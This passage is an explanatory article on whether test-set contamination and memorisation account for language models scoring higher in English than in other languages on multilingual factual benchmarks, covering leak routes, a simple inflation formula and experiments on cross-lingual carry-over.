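# Contamination and memorisation as explanations for high English scores on multilingual factual benchmarks

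## Multilingual factual tests and how their questions leak

Large language models learn from a very large collection of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Developers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. On factual benchmarks, most models score higher in English than in other languages, even when the questions are the same. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is contamination, which means that a benchmark's test questions appear in a model's training data in original, paraphrased or translated form. A model trained on the English questions may be repeating their answers, and its English score would then overstate its factual knowledge. How much of the difference between languages contamination can explain depends on how people build the tests and what happens to the questions after publication.

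Most of these tests are closed-book, meaning that the model has to answer from memory, without supporting text or a search engine. A test item is a question with its correct answer and any answer options. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right. The best-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English benchmark from 2020. Its multiple-choice items cover 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics, and each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

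### How a parallel benchmark is made

A parallel benchmark has the same questions in several languages. Its makers usually take a finished test and have people or software translate every question and option from the language in which the test was first written, called the source language. The answer key stays the same, since an item whose right answer is B in English still has B as its right answer in Igbo. This method is cheap, and it allows a direct comparison because a difference in accuracy between languages cannot come from one language having harder questions.

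Several of these tests are built from MMLU, which was written in English. OpenAI's MMMLU translates it into 14 languages, and Global-MMLU, from the research group Cohere Labs, extends it to 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Translating tests from English is common. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of multilingual test data translated from English at 56%.

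The alternative is to write or collect questions separately in each language. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) did this for 31 languages in *MultiLoKo*. They sampled paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language and had annotators rate each topic from 1 (specific to the language, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (known worldwide, such as YouTube). They dropped topics rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote questions with one short correct answer, other annotators reviewed them, and two more people tried to answer each one so that the researchers could remove questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. Translators then translated the finished English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions in those languages into English. For example, a question about a Bengali radio station was written in Bengali, and its English version is a translation.

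Two widely used tests take their questions from outside the English-speaking world. INCLUDE covers 44 languages, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its questions as coming from regional academic and professional exams. MILU (Multi-task Indic Language Understanding Benchmark) covers ten languages of India plus English, and Uppadhyay and colleagues class it as natively written. These tests avoid the bias of a single source language, but their scores cannot be compared directly across languages. If the Tamil and English questions come from different exams, a lower score in Tamil may only mean that the Tamil exams were harder.

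### The English lead in a 2026 model

The English lead is a model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy in another language on the same questions. Laboratories sometimes publish it in the system card, a technical document that accompanies a new model. In the February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic gave Global-MMLU scores for that model and several others, and sorted the languages into tiers by "resource level", roughly the amount of digital text that exists in each.

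| Language or tier | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English lead (Sonnet 4.6) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | – | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| High-resource average (15 languages) | 91.0% | 1.9 points | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Mid-resource average (14 languages) | 90.2% | 2.7 points | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| Low-resource average (12 languages) | 83.8% | 9.1 points | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Nepali | 89.1% | 3.8 points | 91.8% | 90.3% |
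| Swahili | 87.0% | 5.9 points | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| Hausa | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 12.6 points | 86.2% | 82.4% |
| Chichewa | 78.8% | 14.2 points | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| Igbo | 76.7% | 16.2 points | 88.1% | 85.3% |

The languages that trail English badly are nearly all African. Sonnet 4.6 also scores more than ten points lower in Shona and Somali, which the table leaves out, than in English. French, German, Chinese, Arabic and the other high-resource languages trail by less than two points on average. Any explanation of the English lead therefore has to account for both very small and very large gaps on translations of the same test.

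The five models that Anthropic compared scored almost the same in English, between 92.9% and 94.4%, but ranged from 76.7% to 88.1% in Igbo. Differences in the size of the models' English leads therefore seem to come mostly from their scores in the other language. Ranking the models on these scores calls for some caution, because they used different amounts of reasoning before each answer.

On MILU, by contrast, all five models scored higher in Hindi than in English. Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% in Hindi and 91.7% in English, and its largest shortfall relative to English was 4.7 points, in Malayalam. These results show that models do not always score highest in English when the questions come from Indian sources, but because the questions may differ between languages, they do not show that the models have more knowledge in Hindi.

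The gaps may be shrinking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports an average of 94.0% over the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, compared with 88.7% for Sonnet 4.6. An average that high leaves less room for a large English lead overall. A particular language could still be far behind English, because one language trailing the rest by 20 points lowers the average by only about half a point.

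### What a right answer can rest on

A score of 92.9% is a count of right answers, and a model can arrive at a right answer in more than one way. Take an invented item in the style of MMLU:

*In which city did Australia's federal parliament meet until 1927? (A) Sydney (B) Melbourne (C) Canberra (D) Perth*

The answer is B. Suppose first that the training data contained the item, perhaps several times, with the letter B after the options. The model can then produce "B" because that letter followed those words. This is item memory, and an item that a model answers this way is a memorised item. The model might fail if someone shuffled the options, or asked in which city the parliament first sat in 1901.

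A second model's training data did not include the test item, but did include encyclopaedia articles, histories of Melbourne and biographies of early prime ministers, many of which mention that parliament sat in Melbourne before it moved to Canberra. This model has fact memory, meaning it has learned the fact and can give it in answer to any reasonable wording of the question.

A third model has neither. It has learned that Canberra is the present capital, and the words "until 1927" suggest a move, so C is probably wrong. D is unlikely because Perth is a long way from where most Australians lived. That leaves Sydney and Melbourne, and a random choice between them is right half the time. If the model has also learned that the two cities competed to be the capital, and that the land for Canberra came from New South Wales, Sydney's state, it may infer that Melbourne got the parliament in the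 meantime as compensation. Here the right answer comes from elimination and reasoning from related facts.

All three models print the same letter and get the same credit. Real answers can also mix these sources, and there is some evidence of how much working-out contributes. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global-MMLU when it could write out its thinking at maximum effort than when it had to answer without thinking. The training data behind the two runs was identical, so the extra points came from work done at the time of the question. (Not all of that need be reasoning about options. MMLU has mathematics items, and thinking at length may also help a model to recall a fact.)

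The word "memorisation" causes confusion in this debate because it covers both item memory and fact memory. A factual test is meant to measure fact memory. Nobody can deduce from first principles where a parliament sat in 1926, so a model that remembers it from an article should get credit for the answer. Memorisation is a fault only when the model remembers the test item itself, because benchmark items are a sample from a body of knowledge too large to test in full. A score is informative to the extent that the model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, and item memory raises the score without improving the model's answers to those other questions.

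The line between memorising a test item and knowing the fact is not always sharp. A model can learn from a test item where the parliament met, and then answer other questions about that fact. The model does know the fact, but its score would still be a poor measure of its knowledge of Australian history, because the test would cover exactly the part it had been trained on.

### How test items get into training data

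Developers take much of their training text from the open web. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic's crawler, a program that collects web pages, visits public sites and avoids pages that need a password. Crawlers can usually download any benchmark that is open to all researchers.

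Questions leak most directly through the benchmark's own files. Makers post these on dataset hosts such as Hugging Face, which has both Global-MMLU and MILU, or on code-sharing sites such as GitHub, and other people copy them into their own projects. Questions also leak when papers print sample items, bloggers discuss the ones that models get wrong, or students post exam questions on homework sites.

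A different test, Humanity's Last Exam, gives an unusually concrete picture of this spread. It has 2,500 very hard questions, and in one version the model may search the web. Anthropic published the list of addresses it blocked so that Claude Opus 5 could not look up the answers. The list has dataset hosts, GitHub repositories, research papers, the study sites Course Hero and Studocu, blog posts, a Hacker News thread, and several Chinese and Japanese sites. A page's presence on the list does not prove that it held any questions, but answers do leak online. On BrowseComp, a web-search test with 1,266 questions, Anthropic marked 12 of Sonnet 4.6's answers as wrong because it could attribute them to leaked test data online. Crawlers may also collect the pages that a model can find by searching, and these may become training data for the next model.

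Test questions can also leak through instruction-tuning sets, the collections of requests and good replies that developers use in the later stages of training to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Benchmark items are convenient material for these sets because they already pair a question with a correct reply. Sometimes developers use them openly. Hupkes and Bogoychev note that the team behind the Llama 3.1 models used EXAMS, a benchmark of school examinations in many languages, for training and not for evaluation. Many benchmarks have a separate portion for training, and using it is legitimate. But test items may slip in as well, or somebody may merge several collections and lose track of where the questions came from. A model that has memorised an item can also reproduce it in synthetic data used to train a later model.

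Any of this material can also be translated. People translate instruction-tuning sets to make assistants for other languages, websites publish machine translations of their own pages, and makers of parallel benchmarks translate test items systematically. Through Global-MMLU, one MMLU item can exist in 42 public versions. Uppadhyay and colleagues add parallel corpora, which are collections of texts alongside their translations, as another source of overlap with test data. A model may therefore have translated exposure to an item, meaning that the item appeared in its training data only in a language other than the one it is tested in. Tests with local questions can leak too. Exam questions of the kind INCLUDE uses may have been online, with their answers, before anyone made a benchmark of them. Those copies would be in the local language, so the leak would favour that language over English.

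Developers commonly use canary strings and overlap filters to keep test questions out of training data. A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. An overlap filter removes training documents that share a long run of words or characters with a test item. Both work reasonably well on exact copies, but both fail on translations. A translator has no reason to carry over a meaningless code from the top of the file, and a question in Yoruba shares no long run of words with its English original. A developer could also run the filter against the published Yoruba version, but it would miss another translator's wording of the same question. Uppadhyay and colleagues call word-level overlap inadequate for finding leaks through paraphrase or translation.

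It is hard to keep a published test out of training data altogether, and there is disagreement about how leaks affect the English lead. One view is that they mainly inflate the English score, because most leaked copies are in English and memorising an English item helps less when the question is in another language. A second view is that training on an item in one language makes a model more likely to answer it correctly in all of them, so leaks raise every score and change the lead very little. A third view is that the lead would exist without any leaks, because models learn more facts from English text and handle other languages less well, and because translated tests add translation errors and Western content.

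## The view that leaked questions inflate English scores

MMLU was released in English in 2020. Translations followed from 2023, including OpenAI's professional translations in 2024 and Global-MMLU by 2025. So for about three years, anyone who quoted an MMLU question in a blog post, put it on a study site or merged it into a training set was almost certainly using the English text. The argument that the English lead is overstated starts from this gap. If only the English questions leaked, memorising them would raise only the English score.

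The English questions' head start over their translations is probably longer than the publication dates suggest, because many MMLU questions came from exam papers that were already online. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.2% of a sample of MMLU questions appear in the Pile, a training corpus whose text ends in 2020. Many of those copies are probably older than the benchmark. A Yoruba translation has no such earlier copies, because a translator produced it for the benchmark.

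English also has far more text in which a question can turn up. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a training mix that is less than a tenth multilingual data. The 17 languages in that data do not include Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. Models' answers also show signs of the imbalance. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that models generally recognise the English versions of test items more often than versions in other languages. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) interpreted larger accuracy drops on altered questions in their original language as a sign of contamination.

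### Counts in open training data

Outsiders can count leaked items only in corpora that are open to inspection, which rules out the data behind Claude, GPT and Gemini. The English counts for the open corpora are fairly good. Xu and colleagues took 1,000 MMLU questions, cut each into overlapping stretches of 50 characters, and searched for every stretch. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its stretches appeared in the corpus. By that standard, 27.7% of the questions were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus made for training models, with text up to 2022, and 13.5% were dirty in a single web crawl from January 2025. The search covered only the wording of the questions, so the researchers also had a language model classify the matching documents. Across all the benchmarks they checked, 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's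 own format.

An older count that used a different method produced a similar figure. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched the web for each question joined to its correct answer and checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public web archive. They found 29.1% of MMLU's test questions there, and 24.3% with the answer. MMLU's makers had issued a list of source pages for developers to block, but blocking those pages would have prevented only 1.5% of the leaks because the questions had already spread to other sites.

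The same benchmark question can appear many times in training data. The *K2-Horizon* team found 117,227 matches with MMLU in 66,296 documents before cleaning its data. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the average is roughly eight matches per question, though the matches are surely spread unevenly. *FLUX* (2026) reports only 117 documents with MMLU items, in a much smaller corpus of 62 million documents. Both teams used the same matching tool, and their results are similar relative to the amount of text, at two or three affected documents per billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

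The relevant measure for judging a test score is the share of test items with at least one copy in the corpus, not the share of documents that contain test items. Both reports describe contamination as rare, which is true as a share of documents, but a very small fraction of a large corpus is enough to hold a quarter of MMLU.

There is much less evidence for translated items, because these searches miss them. The best counts come from instruction-tuning data, where *Apertus* (2025), on an open multilingual model, reports hundreds of translated benchmark problems. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on that model's successor, describes a check of one multilingual collection, PangeaInstruct, against 595 benchmarks, which flagged 9,114 samples. The team read 100 of these and estimated that about 71% of all the flagged samples, or around 6,500, were real translations of benchmark items.

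Translation can also unintentionally carry a leak from English into other languages. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) machine-translated 155 million English web documents into 36 languages to provide training text. Of the English documents, 2,841 overlapped with MMLU, and the released dataset still includes their translations, though some of the overlaps may be short phrases and not whole questions. By contrast, *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) searched a large Korean web corpus for the questions in its own Korean mathematics benchmark and found none, but the benchmark was new and its questions had little time to spread.

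Nobody seems to have published the share of Global-MMLU's Swahili or Igbo items that appear in a large pre-training corpus, which would be the most direct evidence. The assumption that models have seen no leaked questions outside English is clearly wrong as a general claim, but it is more believable for some languages than for others. For instance, the 36 languages of MultiSynt/MT are nearly all European, and none is from sub-Saharan Africa. So the assumption is weakest for German or Spanish, where the English lead is small, and most plausible for the African languages where the lead is large.

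The asymmetry also depends on the language a test was first written in. Li and colleagues checked questions from C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, and found 45.8% of them in Common Crawl, a higher share than for the English benchmark MMLU. Leaks favour the source language, and English benefits because so many parallel benchmarks are first written in English.

### How much a leak adds to a score

Three quantities determine how much leaked questions inflate a score. Let K be the clean score, the accuracy the model would have had with no test items in its training data. Let e be the share of test items the model saw in training. Let r be the chance that seeing an item in training leads the model to answer it correctly when it would otherwise have missed it.

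On the unexposed items, a share 1 − e of the test, accuracy is simply K. On the exposed items the model gets K right anyway, and it also gets a fraction r of the remaining 1 − K. Adding the two groups in proportion gives

measured score = (1 − e)·K + e·[K + r·(1 − K)] = K + e·r·(1 − K).

The last term, e·r·(1 − K), is the score inflation. It shrinks as K rises, because a model that already knows most of the answers can gain few more from leaked questions.

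Suppose a model would score 70% in English and 60% in Swahili without contamination. It was exposed to a fifth of the English items (e = 0.2) and none of the Swahili ones, and exposure lets it correctly answer half of the exposed items it would otherwise have missed (r = 0.5). Its English score rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, to 73%. The measured gap is then 13 points instead of 10, so contamination accounts for nearly a quarter of it.

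The next table shows the reported lead for other values of e and r, with the same clean scores.

| Share of English items exposed (e) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.3 points | 11.5 points | 13.0 points |
| 0.2 | 10.6 points | 13.0 points | 16.0 points |
| 0.3 | 10.9 points | 14.5 points | 19.0 points |

Score inflation depends only on the product of exposure (e) and its effect (r), so heavy exposure with a weak effect can inflate scores as much as light exposure with a strong one. Counts from open corpora put e for MMLU somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3 but give no information about r.

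The formula assumes that leaked items are as hard as unleaked ones, so the model's clean accuracy is the same on both. This may well be false. Widely circulated questions may be standard textbook ones, which the model would get right anyway. If its clean accuracy on the leaked items were 85% instead of 70%, the inflation in the example would fall from 3 points to 1.5. But bloggers like to discuss questions that models get wrong. If clean accuracy on the leaked items were 50%, the inflation would rise to 5 points.

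A published score allows a rough estimate of the inflation in a current model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.9% in English on Global-MMLU. Suppose that its training data contained English MMLU questions at the rate found in DCLM-baseline, 27.7%, and that seeing a question always turned a wrong answer into a right one. Without the leaks, its English score would be about 90.2%, so the inflation would be 2.7 points. That is more than the model's average lead over the high-resource languages, which is 1.9 points, but it would only reduce the lead over Igbo from 16.2 points to 13.5. To explain all of the Igbo lead, leaks would have to correct about 70% of the answers the model would otherwise get wrong. The model would therefore need to have seen at least 70% of the English test, even if seeing a question once guaranteed the right answer.

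Anthropic has not published the value of e for Sonnet 4.6, and it could be higher than in any one open corpus. Even so, leaked questions seem to explain small English leads much better than large ones. This is a problem for the view, because the small leads are over languages in which the model is also more likely to have seen translated questions.

### Filters, small gains and the memory of small languages

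One objection is that developers remove leaked questions before training. The *K2-Horizon* team deleted every document that closely matched any of the 18 benchmarks it reports results on, including MMLU. Since the filter does not catch translations, this kind of cleaning could even leave more leaked material in other languages than in English.

This is a good reason not to apply the raw counts to a model with a documented filter. It is less useful for other models, because Uppadhyay and colleagues found no contamination analysis in 87% of the 23 recent model releases they audited. Filters also miss some leaked English text. The *K2-Horizon* filter misses paraphrases, and most of what it removed was a nearly word-for-word match. For a well-filtered model, e in English is probably far below a quarter but not zero.

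Exposure may not help much, which is a more serious problem for the view. Li and colleagues compared models' accuracy on leaked and clean items. If exposure is unrelated to difficulty, accuracy on the leaked items should be K + r·(1 − K), so their figures give a rough value for r. Llama-2 70B got 67.6% of the clean MMLU items right and 70.9% of those that had leaked with their answers, which gives an r of about 0.1. Mistral 7B did slightly worse on the leaked items. At r = 0.1, the 3 points of inflation in the example become 0.6. Idahl and colleagues trained a small model with and without the English documents that overlapped with benchmarks and found no consistent difference in its scores, though they did not test it on MMLU.

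The same comparison gave a different result on C-Eval, where Yi 6B, a multilingual model, scored 67.2% on the clean items and 81.2% on the leaked ones. This implies an r of about 0.43, so large effects seem possible, at least on a test in its source language. All of these values are uncertain. The leaked C-Eval questions may simply have been easier, and some "clean" MMLU items had probably leaked in places the search did not cover, which would hide part of the effect. Li and colleagues also found that larger models tended to gain more from leaks, and the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier. Still, the r = 0.5 used in the example is higher than any value in their MMLU results, so a claim that leaks inflate MMLU scores by several points depends on newer models gaining much more from exposure than those did.

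Another objection comes from research on memorisation across languages. In *Shared Path*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 95 languages and found something closer to the opposite of the expectation that models memorise most in English, where they have the most training text. They used two families of models, mT5 and mGPT, whose training data is public. For each language, they sampled up to 50,000 passages from that data. They gave mGPT the beginning of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 15 tokens exactly. For mT5, which learns by filling gaps, they blanked out short spans instead. They also used looser measures, such as the probability the model assigned to the true continuation.

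Luo and colleagues then examined how memorisation relates to the amount of training text. They built a graph linking two languages whenever the model's internal representations of them were similar enough. For each linked pair, they multiplied the difference in memorisation by the difference in training tokens, then added up the products and scaled the total to lie between −1 and 1. A negative value means that, within pairs of similar languages, the one with less text tends to show more memorisation. For exact memorisation in one mGPT model, the graph-based correlation was −0.24, compared with −0.13 for an ordinary correlation, which ignores similarity between languages. On the probability measure, the figures were −0.56 and −0.36.

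Models do not consistently memorise more in smaller languages, which weakens the argument against thinking that item memory favours English. For exact memorisation, the graph-based correlation was −0.49 in one of the larger mGPT models, −0.13 in another, and between −0.15 and 0.12 in the three mT5 models. Exact memorisation was also rare, at no more than about 1.6% of passages in any model. The method compares similar languages with each other, so it has little bearing on English and Yoruba. Between groups of dissimilar languages, exact memorisation was almost unrelated to the amount of text.

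Memorising running text is also different from scoring higher on test items. Every passage in the study came from the training data, so the results concern what happens after a model has been trained on a text. They are closer to r than to e in the formula, whereas the argument for English inflation is mostly about e. A model could memorise Yoruba web pages easily and gain nothing on a Yoruba test whose items were not in its training data.

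The study is indirect evidence even about r. Reproducing 15 tokens exactly is much harder than picking one of four options, for which a faint association between a question and its answer may be enough. A model may also recite a standard legal notice without being any better at answering questions. Luo and colleagues note that models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times. They sampled their passages to limit the effect of duplicates, whereas popular English test items appear many times.

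The study is evidence against one simple version of the view, that English items are memorised better merely because there is more English text around them. The argument for inflation must instead depend on the number of copies of the items themselves. It also requires that little of the benefit of seeing an item in English carries over when the question is in Swahili.

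## The view that leaked questions raise scores in every language

A model that has memorised an English test item may recognise the same item in Swahili, so the leak can raise its score in both languages. Carry-over is the share of the benefit of seeing an item in one language that appears when the model answers it in another. It is 0 if an English leak does not raise the Swahili score, and 1 if the leak corrects missed answers as often in Swahili as in English. If carry-over is high, as it is on the second view of the English lead, the measured lead may be close to the true lead or even smaller.

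### The carry-over at which leaks cancel out

The inflation formula needs one more term to allow for this. Let K_E be the clean score in English and K_L the clean score in the other language. Suppose that only the English questions leaked. As before, e is the share of items the model saw and r is the chance that seeing an item corrects an English answer it would have missed. With carry-over t, the same exposure corrects a missed answer in the other language with a chance of t·r. The two measured scores are

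English: K_E + e·r·(1 − K_E)

Other language: K_L + e·t·r·(1 − K_L)

and the difference between them is

measured lead = (K_E − K_L) + e·r·[(1 − K_E) − t·(1 − K_L)].

K_E − K_L is the true lead, and everything after it comes from contamination. That part is zero when

t = (1 − K_E) / (1 − K_L).

This break-even point is below 1 whenever the model is better in English, because the model has more wrong answers for a leak to correct in the weaker language, so a less effective leak can add as many points. In the example with clean scores of 70% in English and 60% in Swahili, the break-even carry-over is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The next table uses the same exposure as before, with a fifth of the English items leaked and half of the missed answers on them corrected. The true lead is 10 points throughout.

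| Carry-over (t) | Measured English score | Measured Swahili score | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 60% | 13 points |
| 0.25 | 73% | 61% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 11 points |
| 0.75 | 73% | 63% | 10 points |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 9 points |

Above 0.75, leaked English questions make the measured lead smaller than the true one. The values of e and r determine how far the measured lead moves on either side of this break-even point, but do not affect the point itself.

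Leaked translations narrow the English lead as long as carry-over is no greater than 1. If a fifth of the items leaked in Swahili only, with the same r of 0.5, the Swahili score would rise by 4 points. With a carry-over of 0.5 into English, the English score would rise by 1.5 points, and the measured lead would fall from 10 points to 7.5. So the second view can be right either because carry-over from English is high or because many of the leaked copies are translations.

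### Models trained on translated test questions

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea with an experiment in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. They used two open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, and three English benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). They had LLaMA3 translate the test questions into seven languages. Then they trained separate copies of each model, each on one benchmark in one language, going through the questions 36 times, and tested every copy on the original English questions. For comparison, they trained other copies on the English questions.

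The table shows the English MMLU scores. The carry-over columns show the gain from training on each translation divided by the gain from training on the English questions.

| Language of the training questions | LLaMA3-8B | Carry-over into English | Qwen1.5-7B | Carry-over into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.8% | – | 60.1% | – |
| English | 98.0% | 1 | 97.9% | 1 |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 0.49 | 77.5% | 0.46 |
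| Italian | 79.9% | 0.47 | 75.0% | 0.39 |
| French | 79.2% | 0.45 | 76.1% | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 0.21 | 67.9% | 0.21 |
| Korean | 68.1% | 0.13 | 62.0% | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 66.2% | 0.07 | 62.3% | 0.06 |
| German | 65.3% | 0.04 | 73.2% | 0.35 |

All fourteen copies trained on translations did better in English than the original models, with gains of 1.4 to 17.4 points and an average of about 10. Common detection methods missed nearly all of this exposure, so such a leak could raise an English score without anyone noticing.

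Training on European languages generally helped more than training on Asian ones. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because European languages share more word fragments with English, or because models represent their concepts more similarly. German was an exception for LLaMA3, which gained less from it than from any of the Asian languages. Bad translations are unlikely to be the whole reason, since LLaMA3 also translated the German questions that raised Qwen's score by 13 points.

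Results differed greatly between the other two benchmarks. On MathQA, carry-over into English was between 0.67 and 0.95, and even training on the Korean questions raised LLaMA3's score from 42.0% to 81.7%. On ARC-Challenge, the results were erratic. Training on Italian questions raised LLaMA3's score by 19 points, but training on Korean ones lowered it by nearly 15, and Qwen lost accuracy after training on five of the seven languages. Yao and colleagues attribute the instability to poor translations. It is also possible that so much repetition damaged the models, because it is hard to see how else a model could do worse after training on the answers.

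Training on a test 36 times gives a model far more exposure than most accidental leaks would. The copies trained on English questions learned to correct about 95% of the answers that the original models missed, whereas the comparison of leaked and clean MMLU items in older models suggested a figure closer to 10%. Carry-over is a ratio, so it might be about the same in both cases, but a faint memory of an English question might be too weak for a translation to trigger. The experiment is therefore good evidence that carry-over exists, but weaker evidence of its size after an ordinary leak. Estimating that size requires studies that control the amount of exposure at different stages of training, such as *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025).

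### Different amounts of Arabic exposure

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open models on a fixed set of English training questions plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When tested in English, all four models scored higher on MMLU with each increase in the share of translated test items.

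| Model | No Arabic test items | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 28.4% |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but item memory is probably not the only cause. If a model gained only by remembering individual items, its gain should be roughly proportional to the share of items it saw. Llama made half of its total gain from the first tenth of them. Item memory alone could explain this only if Llama corrected nearly three quarters of its missed answers among the exposed items at 10% exposure, but only about 15% at full exposure. More likely, the Arabic questions also gave the model practice with multiple-choice tests. Total training also rose with exposure because the researchers added the Arabic items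 to an English set of constant size, a limitation they acknowledge. Gemma's result is weaker still, because it began below the 25% expected from random guessing and nearly half of its gain only brought it up to that level.

Mistral is the most convincing case because it was already well above chance and gained 11 points. Full Arabic exposure corrected about 27% of the answers that Mistral would have missed, but that figure is the product t·r, so the carry-over is still unknown. Separating t from r would require a comparison model trained on the English test items, which the study did not have.

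In XQuAD, another benchmark in the study, the model has to find the answer in a passage supplied with the question. English scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 36.4 to 60.6 for Gemma and from 36.4 to 56.9 for Llama. Qwen's score fell slightly before rising, while Mistral's rose from 30.2 to 45.5 at 10% exposure and then fell to 11.4 at full exposure. Abbas and colleagues point out that remembering a question matters less when the passage contains the answer. XQuAD is therefore a poor guide to closed-book tests, but Mistral's drop is another sign that training on leaked material can harm a model as well as help it.

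### Carry-over from English

The main results of both experiments show how a leak in Spanish or Arabic affects an English score, which is important for developers who filter only English text. But the English lead depends mostly on carry-over from English to other languages, because most leaked copies are in English. Carry-over need not be equally strong in both directions. A model that reads English well may recognise an English question it first saw in Arabic, but fail to recognise an Arabic question it first saw in English.

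Yao and colleagues tested copies of LLaMA3 on MMLU in several languages, including one copy trained on the English questions. That copy scored 98.0% in English but averaged only 51.97% across the language versions, a difference of 46 points.

This 46-point lead must be larger than the one LLaMA3 had before the extra training. The original model scored 63.8% in English, and random guessing gives 25%, so its lead would have been about 39 points even if it had guessed in every other language. Training on the English questions therefore widened the lead by at least 7 points, and probably by much more, because LLaMA3 can certainly do better than guess in French or Spanish.

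The same reasoning sets an upper limit on carry-over from English. If the model had started from 25% in the other languages, reaching 52% would mean that it corrected 36% of its wrong answers there, compared with about 95% in English, which is a carry-over of 0.38. A higher starting point gives a lower carry-over, such as 0.13 for a model that started from 45%. Both figures are well below the 0.75 of the worked example. The 36 rounds of English text may also have weakened the model's other languages, so the result combines any benefit of the leak with any damage from the training.

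Training on French questions produced the highest average score across languages, and training on English questions produced the second lowest. In this experiment, English, the language in which questions most often leak, was among the least effective at raising scores in other languages.

### Recognising English novels in translation

*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) measured carry-over from English without training any models. It used passages averaging about 65 tokens from 20 English novels that had probably appeared many times in language models' training data. It matched each passage to the published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations of the book. It also used machine translation to produce versions in Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy, after a search for existing translations in those languages found none. A model that recognises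 a passage in Yoruba must therefore be using something it learned in another language.

In one task the model had to name the book and its author. In another, the researchers hid the one character name in the passage and the model had to supply it.

| Task | English original | Published translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the book (average of all models) | 63.8% | 47.2% | 36.5% |
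| Name the book, with the character's name hidden (average of all models) | 33.6% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Name the book (GPT-4o) | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| Supply the hidden name (GPT-4o) | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% |

The published translations are weak evidence about carry-over, because copies of them may also have been in the training data. The new translations are a cleaner test. Models scored close to zero on books published in 2024, so the clean score is about zero. Carry-over is therefore roughly the score on new translations divided by the score in English. For GPT-4o, this is 0.75 when the task is to name the book, the same as the break-even point in the worked example, and 0.16 when the task is to supply the missing name.

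The two tasks differ so much because they need different kinds of memory. Anyone who has heard of the book can identify a passage that mentions Alice and the White Rabbit, so naming the source requires only fact memory, which a model can get from reviews and encyclopaedia articles. When Srivastava and colleagues hid the character's name, average accuracy on new translations dropped from 36.5% to 6.7%, which suggests that the models relied mostly on the names. Shuffling the words of the published translations, by contrast, lowered accuracy by only about 7 points. One of the models, OLMo, reportedly learned from English text alone but still identified more than 22% of the passages in five of the six new languages. It seems more likely that OLMo recognised the names than that it could read languages such as Tahitian.

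Supplying a hidden name is closer to item memory, since the model has to remember the particular passage. But it is also harder than picking one of four options, so the carry-over for an MMLU item could plausibly fall anywhere between the two figures. Both figures may be too low, because software translates poorly into small languages and better translations might have produced more recognition. They may also be too high for exam questions, because famous novels have far more copies and discussion online, and a model's memory of them may be unusually easy to trigger.

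### Names and numbers as triggers

Translation benchmarks show in more detail what triggers a memorised answer. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on FLORES-200, a benchmark with the same sentences in some 200 languages. The models are Bloomz, a multilingual model whose documented training data includes FLORES, and Llama 3.1 8B, which reportedly had no exposure to it. The paper scores their translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

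Bloomz had plainly memorised the FLORES test. It scored 87.6 when translating FLORES sentences from English into Tamil, but below 1 on two other English-to-Tamil test sets. It also reproduced memorised translations when the source sentence was in a language it barely handled. It scored above 10, higher than Llama, when translating into a few languages from Ewe and Maori, which were not among its training languages.

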